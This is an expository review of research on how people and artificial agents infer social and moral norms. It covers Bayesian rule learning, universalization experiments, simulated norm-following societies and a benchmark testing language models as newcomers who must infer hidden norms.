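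Some psychologists attribute this distinction to emotion, and others to an innate moral grammar, modelled on Noam Chomsky's theory of language. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argue that a child could learn the distinction from little evidence by using the size principle, which psychologists had already applied to word learning. Under this principle, when two hypotheses fit the examples, the one that covers fewer cases gains more support.

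Suppose the narrow rule covers 10 kinds of case, all of them ways of pouring water, and the broad rule covers the same 10 plus another 10 in which someone leaves a puddle alone. If examples of violations are drawn at random from the cases a rule forbids, each kind has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/20 under the broad one. One example of pouring therefore favours the narrow rule by 2 to 1, and three examples favour it by 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1. With equal priors, the narrow rule has a probability of 0.89 after three examples. The girl can infer that leaving a puddle alone is allowed without being told, because if it were forbidden, she would probably have seen someone told off for it.

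A blog post about the paper, *Learning social rules* (2016), describes some of the experiments. Participants saw examples of rule violations in which someone's action caused an outcome, then judged new cases. They extended the rule to other actions with similar outcomes, but not to someone who had failed to prevent the outcome.

The size principle alone probably does not explain how quickly participants in the 2016 study inferred that a rule was about acts. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that they needed only one example. In the nursery case, one example would raise the probability of the narrow rule only from 0.5 to 0.67, so people must already have favoured such rules. This preference could be innate, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that people acquire it because most of the rules they have already learned are about acts. If nine in ten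 of the rules the girl knows are narrow, she starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a narrow rule, and a single example raises them to 18 to 1, or a probability of 0.95. Psychologists use the term "overhypothesis" for such a belief about rules in general.

The calculation also depends on how the examples reach the learner. Adults notice a child pouring water more readily than a child ignoring a puddle. If nine in ten scoldings would be for pouring even under the broad rule, three examples of pouring favour the narrow rule by less than 1.4 to 1. A girl who overlooked this would be too confident that she could ignore puddles. It is also unsettled how widely the size principle applies. In *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, Peterson and colleagues (2017) say the evidence that it is a general law is far from conclusive.

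A learner could use similar reasoning to work out whom a rule applies to. If a cafeteria has equal numbers of locals and tourists, and the first three people scolded over their trays are all locals, the size principle favours a rule for locals over a rule for everyone by 8 to 1. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020) raise this possibility in *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* as an alternative to the view that people are innately biased against outsiders. In *Rational rules*, Nichols extends the statistical account to a principle of liberty, by which people assume that an action is allowed if no rule forbids it.

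If this account is correct, children who come to believe in a duty not to cause harm, but in no matching duty to prevent it, may be drawing a sensible conclusion from the rules they have seen adults enforce. This would not show whether letting someone drown is less wrong than drowning them, because a community that never scolded bystanders would teach its children the same narrow rule either way.

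### Learning how much other people count

Societies differ on how much people should give up for one another and whose interests should come first. Some regard hiring a brother over a stranger as corruption, while others regard it as a duty. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models how children could learn their society's view by watching people's choices.

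The model builds on the earlier idea of a helper whose reward includes another agent's reward. A child cannot learn a separate number for how much each person cares about every other person, since there are far too many pairs and the child will never meet most of them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore derive these numbers from six principles, which give weight to oneself, to family, to members of one's own group, to all people, to those with whom one exchanges favours, and to members of a wider cooperative community. The value that person i places on person j's welfare is:

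α(i, j) = φ(i, j) + the sum of w × f(i, j) over the principles

Here w is the weight that i gives to a principle, and f is 1 if the principle applies to the pair and 0 otherwise. The term φ represents any personal attachment or dislike that the principles don't cover. People then choose according to the Boltzmann rule, weighting other people's welfare by these values.

Suppose a woman can give 10 units of welfare to her brother or 15 to a stranger from another group, and gains nothing herself. If her weights are 0.3 for family, 0.1 for her group and 0.2 for all people, her brother has a total weight of 0.6 because he belongs to all three categories, and the stranger has a weight of 0.2. Helping her brother is then worth 6 to her and helping the stranger 3. If her weights are instead 0.05, 0.05 and 0.5, her brother's total is still 0.6 but the stranger's is 0.5, so the options are worth 6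 and 7.5. With β = 1, she helps her brother with probability 0.95 in the first case and 0.18 in the second. A child who thought the two sets of weights equally likely and saw her help her brother would give the first set a probability of 0.84. The child could then predict how she would treat a cousin whom the child had never met.

The child also assumes that members of a group tend to have similar weights, which vary around a group average that the child has to infer. Each member's choices are evidence about that average, and the average gives the child a first guess about the next member's weights. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model because it infers the individuals' weights and the group average together.

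Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the inference in a simulated society of 20 agents, divided into two groups. The learner saw 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices. No two were exactly alike, and its own family and group made most of them. The learner quickly inferred what these agents valued, but remained very uncertain about the other group. It made more mistakes when inferring who exchanged favours with whom than when inferring who belonged to the wider cooperative community.

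Learners who know what other people value still have to set their own weights, and the paper proposes two ways they might do this. The first, which it calls external alignment, is to move towards the weights of the people they care about. The model does this by averaging those people's weights, weighted by how much the learner values each person. If a girl values her mother at 1 and a neighbour at 0.25, and they place weights of 0.4 and 0.1 on their own group, the girl's weight on that group becomes 0.34. Her new weights may lead her to care about more people, whose values she then includes in the average.

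Learners may also adjust their principles to fit their feelings, which the paper calls internal alignment. Take someone who values each of ten outsiders at 0.1, then becomes so attached to one of them that she values that person at 1.1. The model sets her general weight to the value that fits all ten with the smallest squared error. This is their average, 0.2, so her affection for one outsider doubles the value she places on the other nine. The paper's literary example is Huckleberry Finn, whose friendship with Jim, a runaway slave, conflicts with the values Huck grew up with.

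The simulations then ran over many generations, starting from agents who mostly favoured their families and groups. When 5 per cent of each generation formed an attachment to another agent chosen at random, values hardly changed. At 15 per cent, the society came to favour impartial principles after many generations, and at 25 per cent after only three. If agents formed attachments mainly to those they met often, who were mostly in their own group, this shift took about ten generations even at 25 per cent. Without internal alignment, attachments had no such effect.

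New attachments within a group did not make an impartial society more partial, since its members already valued one another. But an agent who came to hate one outsider gave less weight to outsiders in general. The learning procedure does not distinguish moral progress from moral decline, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note that a demagogue could spread narrow values by external alignment as easily as a saint could spread generous ones.

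All of these results come from simulations without human participants. They show that the proposed kinds of learning could produce both stable traditions and rapid change, but not that real changes, such as the recent shift in attitudes to same-sex marriage, happened this way. The finding that attachments change nothing without internal alignment is a result about the model's equations. To test the idea on people, researchers could measure how much, if at all, a new friendship with one outsider changes how someone treats other outsiders. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied a model of this kind to human judgments, for use in self-driving cars, but it tests how people weigh lives and interests more than how they came to do so.

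### Asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it

The learners so far pick up rules and weights from other people's behaviour. People can also arrive at a rule that nobody has taught or enforced, for instance by asking, "What if everybody did that?" Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) call this universalization in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*. They suppose that people ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do something, rather than if everyone actually did it. For example, society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but it does no harm for everyone to feel free to become one, because most people don't want to.

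Their experiments used threshold problems, in which an action harms nobody if a few people do it but harms everybody if many do. In one of them, twenty people on holiday fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more. If fewer than three use it, nothing bad happens. If more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook and has asked the others about it. In one version, none of them is interested. In the other, all 19 would like to use it but have decided not to because they worry about the fish. In both versions, John knows that nobody else will use the hook and that no rule forbids it.

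John's fishing has the same actual consequences in both versions, yet 76 per cent of participants found it acceptable when nobody else was interested in using the hook, and only 44 per cent did when everybody was. The analysis included about 600 people. Judgments based on consequences or existing rules should not differ between the two versions. Participants might have feared that the other 19 people would change their minds and use the hook, but an observer who expected all of them to do so would think the fish doomed whatever John did.

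A norm could still explain the result, because an onlooker who sees 19 people refrain from something they want to do might infer that they think it wrong. In a further experiment with 250 people, Levine and colleagues therefore kept the others' behaviour constant and varied only whether the new hook could harm the fish population. In both cases, the other fishermen were all interested in the hook but stayed with traditional fishing out of personal commitment, and did not know whether the hook could do harm. When it could not, 93 per cent of participants said it was acceptable for John to use it, compared with 51 per cent when more than five users would destroy the fish population. An observer who inferred norms only from the fishermen's behaviour would reach the same conclusion in both cases, so the participants evidently took account of what a rule would achieve.

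The model expresses this as a comparison between two imaginary worlds:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ[U(0) − U(n)] + b))

U(0) is how well things go if nobody acts, and U(n) is how well they go if all n people who would like to act do so. τ sets how much the difference between them matters, and b sets how strict the person is when the two are equal. With τ = 1 and b = −1, for example, the action is acceptable with probability 0.73 if U(n) equals U(0), and 0.12 if U(n) is lower by 3.

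Philosophers in the tradition of Kant often ask whether an action would defeat its own purpose if everyone did it. To find out whether ordinary people do the same, Levine and colleagues asked participants whether John, who has a tour boat, may use a new motor oil that would kill the fish if many people used it. John would lose nothing if the fish died, but acceptance still fell from 71 to 42 per cent when the fishermen were interested in the oil too, so people were considering everyone's welfare, not just whether John would frustrate his own aims. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of this research, likens this kind of reasoning, called universalization, to working out what all members of a community could agree to.

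Only a minority of participants reasoned in this way. When 350 people judged the fishing story six times with different numbers of interested fishermen, 55 per cent always found John's action acceptable and 18 per cent never did. The answers of the other 27 per cent varied, and changed most where the number of interested fishermen passed the point at which the fish would suffer. The formula matched this group's answers well, but Levine and colleagues fitted it only to this group. They also excluded many people for failing questions about the story, including half of the 700 recruited for this experiment. The percentages therefore describe people who understood and accepted the story's rather artificial premises, and these people may not be typical.

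The experiments cannot show that the 27 per cent judged better than the 55 per cent. It is a respectable philosophical position that John may use the hook because he harms nobody and knows it. A system trained to reproduce the average answer would not consistently follow either view.

Levine and colleagues also tested children aged four to eleven, recruited in a Boston park. In one story, Jimmy wants to take a rock for his collection from a path that the other children like to walk on. In one version, only Jimmy wants a rock. In the other, all the children want one but have left the path alone to keep it intact. In the first story each of 185 children heard, they were more likely to say that taking a rock was all right when nobody else wanted one, and the researchers found no sign that this changed with age. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had believed that such reasoning appeared only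 in adults, typically after philosophical training.

But the evidence from the children is modest. Most heard both stories, and 79 per cent of these gave the same answer to each. Of the rest, 26 changed their answer in the predicted direction and 11 in the opposite direction. The children's study also had no counterpart to the experiment with the two lakes, so the children may have inferred a norm from the others' restraint. The children were all in one American city, so the result does not show whether children learn to ask the question from adults who keep asking it or would ask it anywhere.

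### Deciding when to break a rule

Universalization can also help people see when an existing rule does not apply. Most people accept that nobody should jump the queue, but would let a customer who has dropped a spoon go to the front for a clean one. In *Flexibility in Moral Cognition*, Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2022) propose that people understand the purpose of the queueing rule, which is to treat everyone's claim as equal, and allow exceptions that respect that purpose.

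In one experiment, 58 people watched short videos of a game in which eight characters queue to fetch water. In some videos, the only source is a well that one character can use at a time. In others, there is room for everyone at once, such as along a stream, and the queue only delays those at the back. Participants found it acceptable for a character to leave the queue and go straight to the water in 28 per cent of trials where the queue was necessary and 89 per cent where it was not. No participant applied the queueing rule in every case. The delay that each character caused did not fully explain the judgments either.

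Kwon and colleagues considered whether participants worried that one queue-jumper would tempt others to follow. In a second experiment, they told participants to imagine that all but one of the characters had to choose what to do before the game began, so that nobody could copy anyone else. Participants still disapproved more of leaving a queue that was needed than one that was not.

The fishing stories told participants what would happen if many people used the hook, but the videos left them to work out what would happen if everyone could leave the queue. Kwon, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, modelled how they might do so. Their program uses a forward planner to simulate all eight characters being allowed to leave the queue. Each takes the shortest path to the water, with slight randomness, and treats the others as obstacles. The characters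 jam at a narrow entrance, but on open ground with several wells they all finish sooner. The program runs each scene five times and averages the results.

A second calculation measured what actually happened when one character left the queue: the total time saved or lost, how long others had to wait, how many places they lost, and how unequal the waiting times became. Forty-nine people judged whether the character had acted acceptably in each of 39 scenes, and another 50 judged what would happen if everyone did the same. Both what would happen if everyone did it and what actually happened helped to explain the moral judgments. In one scene, a character slips into a narrow path ahead of the queue. This saves time overall, makes the waiting times more equal and delays others only slightly, but participants thought it wrong. A possible explanation is that, according to the simulation, things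 would have gone badly if everyone had felt free to do it.

These results matter for inferring norms because the rule people state may not be the rule they apply. A program trained on the queue at the well might learn "never leave a queue" and then classify spreading out along a stream as a violation. A program that also learned the rule's purpose could predict this exception. In *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad, Levine and Loreggia (2024) found that a model built around people's preferences predicted judgments about queue-jumping better than standard machine learning did. Rossi, Talamadupula and colleagues present similar work as a way to build AI systems that can depart from a rule when people would.

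Working out the purpose of a rule takes more effort than following it, so people may do so only when the outcome matters enough. In *Resource-rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023) varied the stakes in two moral dilemmas. The higher the stakes, the more often people put effort into reasoning instead of following a general rule. An observer who had seen people only in trivial situations could therefore mistake a rule they follow to save effort for one they firmly believe in. The language models tested in the study gave mixed results, but those models are now several generations old.

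People also tolerate a breach more when more people are breaking the rule. In the 2022 videos where a queue was necessary, participants accepted leaving it in 28 per cent of trials when one character left, 57 per cent when three or four did, and 72 per cent when all eight did. Perhaps they thought the norm had lost its force, or that there was no longer a queue to stand in. Even when all eight left, participants objected in the other 28 per cent of trials.

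## Simulated societies in which agents infer shared norms

The designer of a simulated society chooses its norms, so researchers can count how many of them a newcomer gets right. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built such a society for *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. The society's agents eat apples, own land and share a river, and newcomers must infer the norms by watching the others.

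### Markov games with norms

Eating an apple gives an agent a reward of 1, and every action reduces the agent's reward by 0.01. Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. If everyone eats whatever they can reach and nobody cleans the river, the fields stop producing apples. Each agent has a marked territory, and only a norm would stop others from entering it. Each agent's appearance also identifies it as a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian", so different roles can have different duties.

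Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call this a norm-augmented Markov game, because they add norms, beliefs about norms and a cost of breaking norms to an ordinary Markov game. A norm ν is a function that takes an agent's history (the states it has been in and the actions it has taken) and returns 0 if the agent complied and 1 if it did not. The function needs the history because compliance can depend on past actions, such as whether a farmer has paid the cleaner in the past 30 steps.

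Each agent starts with a prior for every possible norm, which is its degree of belief that the whole population will comply with that norm nearly all the time. It also has a cost C(ν) for breaking the norm ν. If R is the agent's original reward and h its history, the agent plans for a reduced reward:

R′ = R − Σ P(N | h) × [the sum of C(ν) × ν(h) over the norms ν in N]

The outer sum covers every possible normative system N. Suppose an agent is 60 per cent sure that apples on other agents' land are off limits, and the penalty for breaking this rule is 1. Taking such an apple is worth 1, minus 0.01 for the step and 0.6 for the expected penalty, which leaves 0.39.

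In this model, believing in a norm means predicting what everyone will do. The prior does not distinguish a binding rule from a habit that everyone happens to share, such as sitting by the window. A norm is binding because breaking it carries a penalty, which the designer sets. If the penalties are high enough and everyone believes firmly in the same norms, those norms will be stable, whatever they require.

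A prohibition consists of some actions and a result that they must not have. For example, an agent may not move onto someone else's square if it contains apples. An obligation has a trigger, a required outcome and a deadline. For example, a cleaner that finds more than 30 per cent of the river polluted must clean the river within 20 steps.

Prohibitions are easy to plan around, since they only penalize certain moves. Obligations can take many steps to fulfill, so the agents handle them separately. An agent normally collects apples while avoiding forbidden moves. When something triggers an obligation, the agent stops collecting and works toward the required outcome. If several obligations are pending, it fulfills them in order. It doesn't prepare for future obligations, so a cleaner would not stay near the river just because the water would soon need cleaning.

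An agent unsure of the norms should in principle average over every possible set of them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use two simpler methods. In thresholding, the agent obeys only the norms it considers at least 95 per cent probable. In sampling, it draws a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, follows them for 10 or 15 steps, and draws again. It therefore follows a norm it considers 60 per cent probable about 60 per cent of the time.

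### Inferring each norm separately

The agents consider 68 possible norms, which the researchers generated by combining features such as dirt levels, numbers of apples and roles. Any subset of the 68 could be in force, which makes about 3 × 10²⁰ normative systems, far too many to compare. The learner therefore updates its belief in each norm as if no other norm existed:

P(ν | a) ∝ P(a | ν) × P(ν), with P(a | ν) ∝ exp(Q_ν(a))

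Here Q_ν(a) is the value of action a to an agent who follows only the norm ν. The learner computes this value by planning, as the observer in the corridor did for a step towards the coffee machine.

Every norm starts with a probability of 0.05. Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent beside an apple on someone else's land can only take it or walk past. Without a norm, taking it is worth 0.99 and walking past is worth −0.01, so the agent walks past with probability 0.27. With a norm against taking it and a violation cost of 1, both options are worth −0.01, so the agent walks past with probability 0.5. Seeing one agent walk past raises the probability of the norm from 0.05 to 0.09, and seeing this ten times raises it to 0.96. The ten observations can be of different agents, as in Tan and Ong's model.

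### Too many norms

In the main experiment, three experienced agents, one in each role, were certain of five norms: two prohibitions and three obligations. A single learner watched them for 300 steps and began to obey each norm once it was 95 per cent sure of it. The researchers ran this 13 times and varied the number of norms in force. The table shows recall (the proportion of norms in force that the learner accepted) and precision (the proportion of accepted norms that were in force).

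| Steps | Recall, five norms | Precision, five norms | Recall, one norm | Precision, one norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.06 |

With five norms in force, the learner eventually accepted about four of them. Its precision was 0.32, so it must have accepted about 13 norms in total, about nine of them false. The same rough arithmetic gives about nine false norms when only one norm was in force, and 11 or 12 when there were two, three or four. Further observation lowered the learner's precision.

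Many of the false norms overlapped with true ones. The list contained separate duties to clean the river at 30 per cent dirt, at 35 per cent and so on up to 60 per cent. Suppose a learner sees the river at 40 per cent dirt three times, and the cleaner cleans it each time. Suppose each cleaning is ten times as probable with a duty at 30 per cent, a duty at 35 per cent or both as it would be with neither. If the learner judges each duty separately, the probability of each rises from 0.05 to 0.98. If the learner judges them together, each has a probability of 0.51, and the probability that both are in force is about 0.03. Once one duty explains the cleaning, there is little reason to believe in the other. A learner that updates each norm separately can't account for this effect, which statisticians call explaining away.

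Other false norms came from the way the environment worked. The experienced agents kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved around while it was more than 55 per cent dirty. The learner concluded that moving was forbidden above that level. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call cases like this "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

The learner also missed a real norm. The farmer had a duty to pay the cleaner in apples, but had to run after the cleaner to do so and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner's average confidence in this duty was only 0.4, because the learner treated the failures as evidence against it. People usually recognise that a duty can be both real and hard to fulfil. To do the same, the learner would have to consider whether the farmer's goal was to pay.

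*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020), whose method infers norms from agents' plans without observing any punishment, argues that a false prohibition is not a problem in practice if it concerns states that compliant agents can't reach anyway. By this argument, the ban on moving beside a filthy river is harmless while the river stays clean. But if the cleaner disappeared and the dirt rose above 55 per cent, learners who had accepted the ban would stand still when somebody needed to walk to the river and clean it.

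### Welfare with and without norms

The researchers also compared a society whose experienced agents followed all five norms with one whose experienced agents followed none. In the first, the agents' total reward kept rising and few fields dried out, while in the second the fields dried out quickly. Most of the benefit seems to have come from cleaning the river. The bans on picking apples where few were left made little difference, possibly because the agents gave up about as many apples by obeying them as they later gained.

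This experiment is better evidence about the norms than about learning them. The designers chose norms that suited the environment, and three of the four agents knew them from the start. A learner that inferred a harmful norm from the same kind of evidence would have followed it just as closely.

### Norms that die out

A norm lasts only if new members learn it before the old ones leave. To test this, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan simulated six agents of staggered ages, two in each role. Three of the original six knew the norms. When an agent died, a child replaced it in the same role and initially assigned each norm a probability of 0.05.

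The ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. A child could learn it from all five other agents. But the agents did not reliably pass on the obligations, even with lifetimes of 600 steps. In some runs the whole group forgot them, including agents who had once complied. The researchers had not expected this, since the learner in the first experiment had picked up most obligations within 300 steps.

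One likely reason is that the obligations depended on role. A child cleaner could learn the cleaner's duties only from the other cleaner, and only when the river was dirty enough to require cleaning. The other likely reason is that the agents drew new norms every ten steps. If a new draw left out an obligation, they abandoned it halfway and went back to collecting apples. If reaching and cleaning the river takes 20 steps, for example, the duty must come up in two draws in a row. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of the duty will then finish the job 81 per cent of the time, but one that is 50 per cent sure will finish it only 25 per cent of the time. Fewer completed jobs give the others less evidence of the duty, which lowers their confidence and leads to still fewer completed jobs.

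The experiment does not show how much each cause contributed. If sampling was the main cause, the forgetting is partly an artefact of it, and agents that kept to an obligation until they had fulfilled it might pass it on. An obligation that few people fulfil, and only rarely, would still be hard for the next generation to learn.

### Norms that nobody started

In the last experiment, three learners began with no norms in force. Each of the 68 possible norms has a probability of 0.05, so an agent's first random draw contains three or four norms on average. The agent tries these out, and the others, who assume that everyone else already knows the norms, treat its behaviour as evidence of which norms exist. A norm that one agent tries out can therefore spread to the whole group without any punishment.

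The researchers measured agreement by comparing two averages of the agents' beliefs. If two agents believe in a norm with probability 0.99 and the third with probability 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.68. The geometric average, which is the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together, is only 0.37, because a single sceptic lowers it much more. For the leading norms, the ordinary average rose gradually and the geometric average then rose sharply, which means that the last doubters had come to believe in the norms too. But the researchers plotted only norms that the agents ended up believing with at least 95 per cent confidence, so the curves show how agreement develops but not how often agents fail to reach it.

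Many of the norms that emerged served no purpose. Two of the most common forbade agents to move when the river was very dirty, and another forbade them to move while facing east. The most frequent norms apparently emerged in about eight of the 13 runs. Some norms were useful, such as a duty for egalitarians to clean the river. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute the pointless norms to the built-in cost of violation, which makes an agent obey any norm it believes in, whether or not the norm does any good. They expect agents that complied more strategically to arrive at more beneficial norms.

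According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, many norms in real societies are inefficient and even widely unpopular, and the purpose a norm serves is usually not the reason it arose. An observer who correctly infers a norm therefore can't assume that it is useful.

Yet pointless norms may be indirectly useful. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019) argue that "silly rules" help people see whether a group enforces its rules. Suppose a newcomer to a village wants to know whether the neighbours would act against a thief. Thefts are rare, so it could take years to find out. But if the village also forbids hats at the table, somebody will forget the rule every week or so. Suppose the newcomer initially thinks the village is as likely to enforce its rules as not, and that people object to 80 per cent of breaches in villages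 that enforce their rules and 10 per cent in villages that don't. If the newcomer then sees three people wear hats at the table, and others object each time, the probability that the village enforces its rules rises from 0.5 to 0.998.

This works only if people who enforce the rule about hats also enforce the rule about theft. If they scold people about hats but ignore theft, the newcomer will feel safe without reason. The argument also does not explain the norms that emerged among the apple trees. That experiment had no punishments, so no one could have learned from the ban on moving while facing east whether the group enforced its rules.

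### Punishment as evidence

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left sanctions out to study how agents learn what the norms are. They point out that a sanction can be both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to comply with it. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues had already used sanctions as evidence in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2016). Their observer watches agents travel through a network of places and considers norms such as "never visit this place" or "after that place, go straight to this one". Their method learns from both compliance and violation, whereas earlier methods required agents to comply nearly all the time or to be punished often.

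For each norm, the observer tracks the odds that it exists versus there being no norms at all, and updates them based on the route an agent took and any punishments along the way. The calculation allows for breaches that nobody sees, breaches that people see but don't punish, and punishments unrelated to any norm, such as those given out of malice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people see 60 per cent of breaches, punish half of those, and also punish any step without good reason 1 per cent of the time. A punishment after a possible breach is then about 31 times as probable if the norm exists as if it doesn't. An unpunished breach is about 0.7 times as probable, so roughly ten of them cancel the evidence from one punishment. This calculation leaves out the choice of route, which is also evidence because agents are less likely to choose a route that breaks a norm.

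In simulations, the observer needed relatively few observations before it could comply with the norms, and it did better than existing methods. But it had to know, at least roughly, which plans the other agents might be following. Like the learner among the apple trees, it also considered only one norm at a time. Some norms are impossible to tell apart. If an agent can get from a to d only through b or c, forbidding b after a has the same effect as requiring c after a.

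In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) build agents that learn norms without being given a list of possible ones. The agents show disapproval by zapping one another with a beam, and all of them have access to a record of who could have zapped whom and whether they did. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would approve of a given behaviour. The agents also have a built-in motive to punish whatever the group disapproves of.

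If early zaps happen to hit free riders, who leave the work to others, the classifiers learn this pattern, more agents start punishing in the same way, and working becomes more attractive. In two simulated problems that required cooperation, groups of these agents free-rode less and earned more. The process strengthens patterns that arise by chance, so a group may settle on a worse way of cooperating than others available to it. Köster and colleagues (2022) had earlier given agents a ready-made classifier and, according to Vinitsky and colleagues, found that it could help them learn to enforce and follow norms.

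The two methods interpret a lack of punishment differently. Vinitsky and colleagues count an agent as approving of another's behaviour if it could have zapped the other but did not. Cranefield's observer allows for the possibility that nobody noticed the behaviour or made the effort to punish it. If agents punish only three in ten breaches, the public record will mark the other seven as approved. A classifier could still learn that such behaviour is punished more often than other behaviour, but it might underestimate how strongly the group objects.

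All these methods have trouble when norms change. Suppose agents have followed a rule against taking apples from other agents' land, leaving 100 such apples alone, and then abolish it. By the earlier calculation, an observer would have to see them take about 160 such apples before its belief in the rule returned to its starting point. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on agents that follow norms, raises the question of whether an agent can adapt to drifting norms without relearning everything. One possible remedy is to assume that a norm has a small probability of changing at each step, as Baker and colleagues did for goals.

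### Hundreds of steps against millions

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that their agents need far less experience than model-free agents, which learn by trial and error which actions bring reward and have no model for planning ahead. They contrast their agents' 300 steps with the millions that model-free approaches to norms require. Zhi-Xuan's 2025 thesis renames the framework a norm-augmented stochastic game and repeats the claim that it needs orders of magnitude less data.

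The systems being compared have very different starting points. The Bayesian learner receives a list of 68 norms that includes all the true ones, and it cannot learn a norm that is not on the list, however much it observes. If each norm has a prior probability of 0.05, about 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough, on average, to identify exactly which ones are in force.

The Bayesian learner also starts with a reasonably accurate model of how the environment works and what the other agents want, and it can see everything they do. A model-free agent must learn to find food before it can notice that others are refusing food, so it uses much of its experience to learn what the Bayesian learner's designer has already supplied.

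Finally, the Bayesian learner has a built-in motive to comply with norms, so it only needs to learn what they are. Vinitsky and colleagues instead give their agents a built-in motive to punish, and the agents must still learn from experience that complying is worthwhile.

A fair test would give both kinds of learner the same task and the same prior knowledge, and would measure computing time as well as steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that their method needs more computation at run time, because the learner has to plan under the norms it is considering. Without such a test, the claim holds for the amount of experience the agents need, but much of the reduction probably comes from knowledge the designer built in.

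This is not necessarily a weakness, since a visitor to a foreign cafeteria also arrives knowing how to walk, what people eat and roughly what rules cafeterias have. But supplying the same knowledge for the real world is difficult. In *Beyond Preference Alignment*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Zhi-Xuan says the main obstacle to using the method more widely is that it needs an explicit model of the world. Zhi-Xuan thinks it plausible that a self-driving car could use the method to learn the different driving conventions of San Francisco, Vietnam and India, because driving is narrow enough to model in detail.

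### Values that differ between agents

Agents that share norms can still differ in their values. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) score each option on several values and define an agent's value system as the weights it gives those values.

Suppose a route through town scores 8 for speed and 2 for safety, while the ring road scores 5 for speed and 6 for safety. A driver with weights of 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for safety values the town route at 6.8 and the ring road at 5.2, so goes through town. Another driver, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, values them at 3.8 and 5.7, so takes the ring road. Given the scores, an observer can infer the weights from the drivers' choices, much as inverse reinforcement learning infers the weights on known features.

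Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also want to learn the scores, which define what counts as "safe" in a given setting. Their algorithms learn from demonstrations and from comparisons between courses of action. They tested the algorithms in two simulations, one of firefighters and one of drivers on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. Learning what the values meant was especially hard in the firefighter simulation. In the driving simulation, correlated values caused the difficulty. If the fastest route is usually also the cheapest, a driver's choices reveal little about whether speed or cost matters more to them.

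The designers still have to name the relevant values in advance, and they assume that values are the main influence on what an agent does. Norms could mislead a learner that makes this assumption. For example, a driver who avoids a residential street because the neighbourhood has a rule against through traffic would seem to value quiet highly. The learner would need to infer shared norms together with the weight each agent gives to each value.

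### Language models as newcomers

Language models know a great deal about everyday life and do not need a list of possible norms. But testing them on familiar norms can't show whether they inferred a norm or remembered it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 50 made-up, arbitrary norms. Some forbid certain areas or doors, some require moving and waiting in a fixed rhythm, some require zigzag queues, and others determine who may take which seat.

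The newcomer enters a simulated place such as a café or clothing shop, with five to nine scripted agents. It has its own errand, such as ordering at the counter and leaving. A red X appears on any agent that breaks the hidden norm. After each of 200 steps, the language model states in words what it thinks the norm is. After the last step, it faces new situations and cannot revise this belief. It succeeds only if it completes the errand without breaking the norm, and the researchers arranged each test so that the shortest route broke it.

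| Newcomer | Success in the familiar layout | Success in a new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was twice as successful when it was told the norm, so its main problem was working out what the norm was. Smaller models succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. The human figure is not fully comparable with the models' figures, because fifty people tried two norms each, from a set of 25, and the table uses only the best performance on each norm. It shows that people can solve the tasks, but not how well they do on average.

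The strongest language models learned mostly in the first 50 steps, and mainly from being punished themselves. They learned less from seeing others punished and almost nothing from seeing others comply. Between steps 40 and 96 of one run, GPT-5.6 Sol's inferred norms included a rule that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. Other agents broke this supposed rule 173 times in that period without receiving a red X. Every violation in this environment receives one, so an observer who knew that would have rejected the rule after the first unpunished breach. The model dropped it only when it was punished itself.

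The design of the test may have contributed to this. Each model could see only the last ten steps but kept a permanent record of violations, so it lost evidence from compliant behaviour unless it had already used that evidence to revise its belief. Even so, ten steps with several other agents contain dozens of moves, and GPT-5.6 Sol ignored them for more than 50 steps.

In another test, Li and colleagues gave all the scripted agents a habit that was unrelated to the norm and that no agent was punished for lacking. They used the eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect record. The model remained perfect on six of them and never mistook the habit for the norm. The sanctions apparently helped it distinguish a rule from a regularity in behavior, which the learner in the apple-tree simulation could not do.

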